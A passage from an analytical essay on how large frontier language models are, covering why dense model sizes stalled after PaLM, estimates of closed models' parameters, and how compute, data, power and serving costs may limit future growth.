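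This method cannot estimate the size of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini was one of the landmarks. A question entered the sixth tier only if Gemini answered it, which guaranteed Gemini a high score there. The first version of the method gave an estimate of about 41 trillion parameters for Gemini.

Qwen3-Max provides a small independent test of Li's estimates, because Li treated it as a closed model but Alibaba has disclosed that it has over a trillion parameters. Li estimated 606 billion, with an interval of 189 billion to 1.9 trillion. The interval is consistent with Alibaba's disclosure, but the central estimate is at least 39% too low.

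### What the methods support together

Li's line can also be applied to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the scores in his paper. The intervals for both use the factor of 3.2 that he reports for the other models.

| Model | Leak | Speed and price | Knowledge test, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | – | 0.62 trillion (0.19–2.0) |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.2 trillion (0.1–0.4) | 0.39 trillion (0.12–1.2) |
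| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |

The leaked size of GPT-4 is only just inside the interval from the knowledge test. Both methods indicate that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4, but their estimates of how much smaller differ. Erdil estimates that it is an eighth of GPT-4's size, while the knowledge scores imply a little under two thirds. Both could be partly right if GPT-4o is sparser than GPT-4, because speed depends more on active parameters and knowledge more on total parameters.

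The best guess for GPT-5.5 is a total in the low trillions of parameters, though it could be below one trillion. The interval for this estimate includes Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so this evidence doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is larger.

Active parameter counts are even harder to establish, and they matter most for a comparison with PaLM. Every sparse model in the first table has fewer active parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion. But a closed developer could have trained a dense model with more than PaLM's 540 billion parameters. To outside users, it would seem much like a sparse model with a larger total, because both would be slow, expensive and able to recall many facts.

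## Whether the pause marked a lasting limit

More than four years after PaLM, no leading developer has published a larger dense model, though several could train one. The largest known training run used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM's, and sparse models passed PaLM's 540 billion total parameters long ago. If the pause marked a limit, it was on how many parameters developers want to use for each token.

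### Ceilings from 2022 and 2023

In January 2023, Patel put the practical limit for a compute-optimal dense model between 1 and 10 trillion parameters. He based this on the hardware of the day and added that better chips and training methods were coming, so the limit was temporary even on his account. The lower end no longer looks like a limit, because xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about four times the compute that a trillion-parameter model of this kind needs. Nobody has published a dense model inside Patel's range, so the upper end has not been tested directly. According to its title, his article set out to explain how GPT-4 would get past the limit, and if the leaked description of GPT-4 is right, it did so with a sparse design.

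NVIDIA had used 3,072 GPUs for its speed test of a trillion-parameter model. Summit, the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer in July 2022, had 27,648, nine times as many. From these numbers, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that dense language models with more than 10 trillion parameters would probably need memory outside the GPUs, bigger supercomputers, or communication between supercomputers.

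This inference is based on a trillion parameters requiring 3,072 GPUs, but NVIDIA used that many for speed. Its cluster held six copies of the model, each on 512 GPUs. Summit's older V100s have 16 GB of memory each, a fifth as much as the A100s in NVIDIA's cluster. Counting one copy instead of six multiplies the estimate for Summit by six, and allowing for the smaller memory divides it by five, which gives about 11 trillion parameters instead of nine. The conclusion was therefore roughly right for Summit, but only because the two errors nearly cancelled out.

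Compute was also a tighter limit than memory. Training a compute-optimal dense model with 10 trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy all of Summit for about 275 years at 40% utilization. Slightly more than 2,000 A100s have enough memory to hold the model during training.

OpenAI later connected several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. According to a page of notes titled *GPT 4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute for the run. Connecting clusters was one of the three solutions that Villalobos and colleagues had listed, but OpenAI needed it for speed rather than memory.

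Villalobos and colleagues also expected the parameter gap to disappear within a couple of years, and this prediction was more accurate. In February 2023, Meta released its first-generation LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters, a size inside the gap.

### Two forecasts from December 2024

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected that generation in the first half of 2025.

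xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 pass this test if Elon Musk is right about their size. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of the two earlier models. That makes them 3 trillion each, against the leaked 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of theirs. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, written after GPT-4.5 came out, says that most frontier models had been smaller than GPT-4. That is an outsider's judgement as well, so nobody can score the forecast firmly, but it looks more like a miss than a hit.

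Erdil also put about 60% on sizes growing less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period that ends around the first half of 2028. Tenfold growth from 3 trillion parameters would mean 30 trillion, and the largest announced plans are for 10 trillion. But if the typical model of early 2025 had only 1 trillion, a single 10-trillion-parameter model would be enough to prove him wrong. His second forecast is therefore more likely to hold if his first one was right.

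### The best dense model for today's compute

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the best size for a dense model is √(C/120) parameters, where C is the training compute in FLOPs. The table gives this size for actual, estimated and hypothetical amounts of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Best dense size (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, estimated | 0.42 | 8.4 |
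| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Lower end of Patel's range | 1 | 20 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, largest known run | 2.0 | 41 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Forum author's guess for a 2026 model | 3.3 | 66 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | Upper end of Patel's range | 10 | 200 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | Same author's guess for a 2028 model | 13 | 260 |

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, already used the figure for Grok 4 in September 2025. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the record would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the 14 months since Grok 4's release. Growth may have slowed, but developers have also become more secretive, and public information is not enough to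 separate the two effects.

The two guesses come from a post on the forum LessWrong. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is one person's estimate, and Anthropic has published neither the model's size nor its compute.

Two trillion parameters is probably too high for Grok 4's compute, because the formula applies only to compute used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If half of the compute went into reinforcement learning, the best size for a dense model falls to 1.4 trillion parameters, which is still 2.6 times the size of PaLM.

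The hardware for the upper end of Patel's range is now under construction. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size a month. At that speed, training a compute-optimal dense model would take about nine days with a trillion parameters and over two years with 10 trillion. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time for 10 trillion parameters to two and a half months.

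The price has fallen too, though by less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At the same price per operation, the 10-trillion-parameter model would cost $12 billion to train, compared with Patel's estimate of about $30 billion.

A developer with that much compute would still be unlikely to train a dense model. Sparse models do best with more text per active parameter, and *How to update if pre-training is dead*, another forum post, suggests 240 tokens when one parameter in 32 is active. The compute formula then becomes

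C ≈ 6 × N × 240N = 1,440N²

where N is the number of active parameters. For Grok 4's compute, this gives 590 billion active parameters and a total of up to 19 trillion. The ratio of 240 is a rough extrapolation, but the result helps explain why PaLM's record for dense models has lasted. Even with 200 times PaLM's compute, the best sparse model would use only slightly more parameters per token than PaLM did.

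### The pause of 2025

Growth faltered again in 2025, this time in training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for it, fifteen times GPT-4o's price in late 2024. Many people found the model disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training it took less compute than training GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation.

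GPT-4.5's benchmark scores are decent evidence that pretraining still worked, contrary to the view that larger models had stopped getting better. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compared the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months of 2024, so their methods differed little and the differences between them mostly reflect compute. The essay used the relationship between their compute and benchmark scores to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. However, a trend from one company's models is an imperfect guide to another's.

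Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models than more pretraining. From about September 2024, developers learned to improve a finished model's reasoning through more post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Until then, most language models had received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so tripling the post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though it bases that figure on limited data and the saving varies between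 benchmarks.

OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which Epoch AI attributes to lack of time. Post-training a large model requires many slow and expensive experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model soon because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI had enough money for research, and its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, most of it for work other than final training runs.

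Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts more weight on the supply of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the magazine that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to run experiments and to serve its users, and serving users took 44% of its compute by one estimate. Josh You considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because it requires ten times as much capacity each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible.

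A limited supply of chips is a better explanation for 2025 than for 2022. In 2021, NVIDIA and Google already had enough chips to train a trillion-parameter model at the old ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers could have trained a larger model in both periods, but cheaper methods offered more improvement for the money. In 2022, they could train a model on more text or fine-tune it to follow instructions, and in 2025 they could teach it to reason.

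Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon require a lot of compute as well. GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, but no public figure for its compute confirms or refutes the prediction. Josh You expected no run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If the forum author's guess about Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic reached that scale at least six months before 2027.

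### Plans for 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Several developers have announced or reportedly begun larger models. Alibaba said in September 2026 that Qwen 4 was in training and that it expected the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters (*Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, press release, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). That is two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max. In November, the company said it was training its next model on chips of its own design (*Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, Global Times, 2026).

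ByteDance's plans are less certain. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, citing the Financial Times, says that ByteDance was already pretraining a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters in August 2026. Reuters could not verify this. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) put the number at 5 trillion. The Financial Times also cites industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Anthropic's smaller Fable 5, but does not explain how they were made. Anthropic does not disclose the size of either model.

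xAI's record is a reason to discount such plans. Musk promised the 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 for early 2026. On 10 November 2026 the model was still unreleased, and he said that it should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

Even if all these models appear, they may not restore the growth that people expected in 2021. Erdil calculated that the trend after GPT-3 would have led to models of nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, so the new plans are at least two years behind it. The planned models are also almost certainly sparse, so one could set a record for total parameters without setting one for active parameters or training compute. If Alibaba built a 10-trillion-parameter model with the same active share as Qwen3.8-Max, 4%, it would use 400 billion parameters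 per token, fewer than PaLM. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, would take 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a sixth of Grok 4's compute and less than a hundredth of what a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size would need.

### Data, power and serving as the next limit

The last column of the table above suggests that data may be the next limit. A compute-optimal dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Qwen3-Max was trained on. Sparse models need even more text for the same compute. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the best sparse model for Grok 4's compute would already need 140 trillion tokens. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts that the largest model of 2028 will need 4.5 times as much text as is available.

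Developers can respond to a shortage of text by repeating it or by having models write more, though repetition hurts very sparse models most. A data shortage alone would push model sizes up, because a developer who runs out of text but still has compute can spend it on a larger model. Suppose the 10-trillion-parameter dense model has 4.5 times too few tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, its loss above the floor rises from 0.027 to 0.036. Making the model 4.5 times larger, which uses the compute that the missing text would have taken, brings the loss back down to 0.030. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and hardly anyone could afford to serve a dense model with 45 trillion parameters.

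As part of his argument in 2023, Patel wrote that the chips and network for a cluster of a million A100s would use more power than a nuclear reactor generates. Developers have since built data centres on that scale. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of one large reactor. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (the A100's successor), or about 2.1 million A100s by You's estimate that an H100 is worth about three A100s.

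Power and chips are more likely to slow growth than to stop it. Alibaba aims for more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that global supply chain shortages limit how fast it can build, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10% to 15%. They can therefore grow faster than the world's supply, but only briefly. If their combined share is close to half, taking all the rest would only double their compute, which is about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

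Longer training runs are another source of growth that cannot last, because a developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and it thinks growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold.

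Serving cost is the strongest candidate for a limit on model size itself. Erdil calculated that hardware available in 2024 could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters, the size Huang had forecast for 2023, at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. A million tokens would then take 14 to 28 hours, or roughly $110 to $220 per hour of writing, which is why Erdil thought such a model would cost close to as much as hiring a person. He speculated that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would outperform it by reasoning for longer on the same budget. The models and plans of 2026 fall within that range, but they would also do so if chips or training cost were the constraint.

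There is recent evidence that serving costs hurt even a large company. In November 2026, after xAI tightened the usage limits of its agent Grok Bot, Musk wrote that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early*. However, an agent calls its model many times for each task, and subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the episode is better evidence of how people use models than of how many parameters a company can afford.

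Serving also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from smaller models, so not all of it makes larger models more practical to serve. Better chips do, and Erdil expects them to raise the best model size, because a larger model makes better use of a generous reasoning budget. A developer can also reserve its largest model for the hardest work. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks and its newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models for particularly demanding ones, so the cost of serving the average user no longer determines the size of the largest model.

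### Forecasting from one input

The 2021 forecasts extrapolated the growth in parameter counts and treated it as progress in AI as a whole. This works only while developers keep using parameters, training text, post-training and reasoning time in the same proportions. These inputs can partly replace one another, so developers spend more on whichever improves the model most for its price. When prices change, growth in one input can stop within months while the models keep improving.

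Training compute is a better measure than parameters because it reflects both model size and the amount of training text, but it doesn't reliably identify the best models either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Over the same period, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

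Comparing how much compute each route needs for the next improvement gives a better forecast and shows when developers will stop substituting one route for another. In late 2024, post-training took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. One estimate Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it catches up with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute adds substantially to the total, and a larger model becomes attractive again. Switching to the revised scaling laws likewise saved compute only once.

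The pause in parameter growth is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because parameter count is only one input to a model's performance. Stronger evidence would be a larger model that performs no better than a smaller one, even with the same post-training and enough training text for its size. Nobody has published that comparison for a dense model larger than PaLM.
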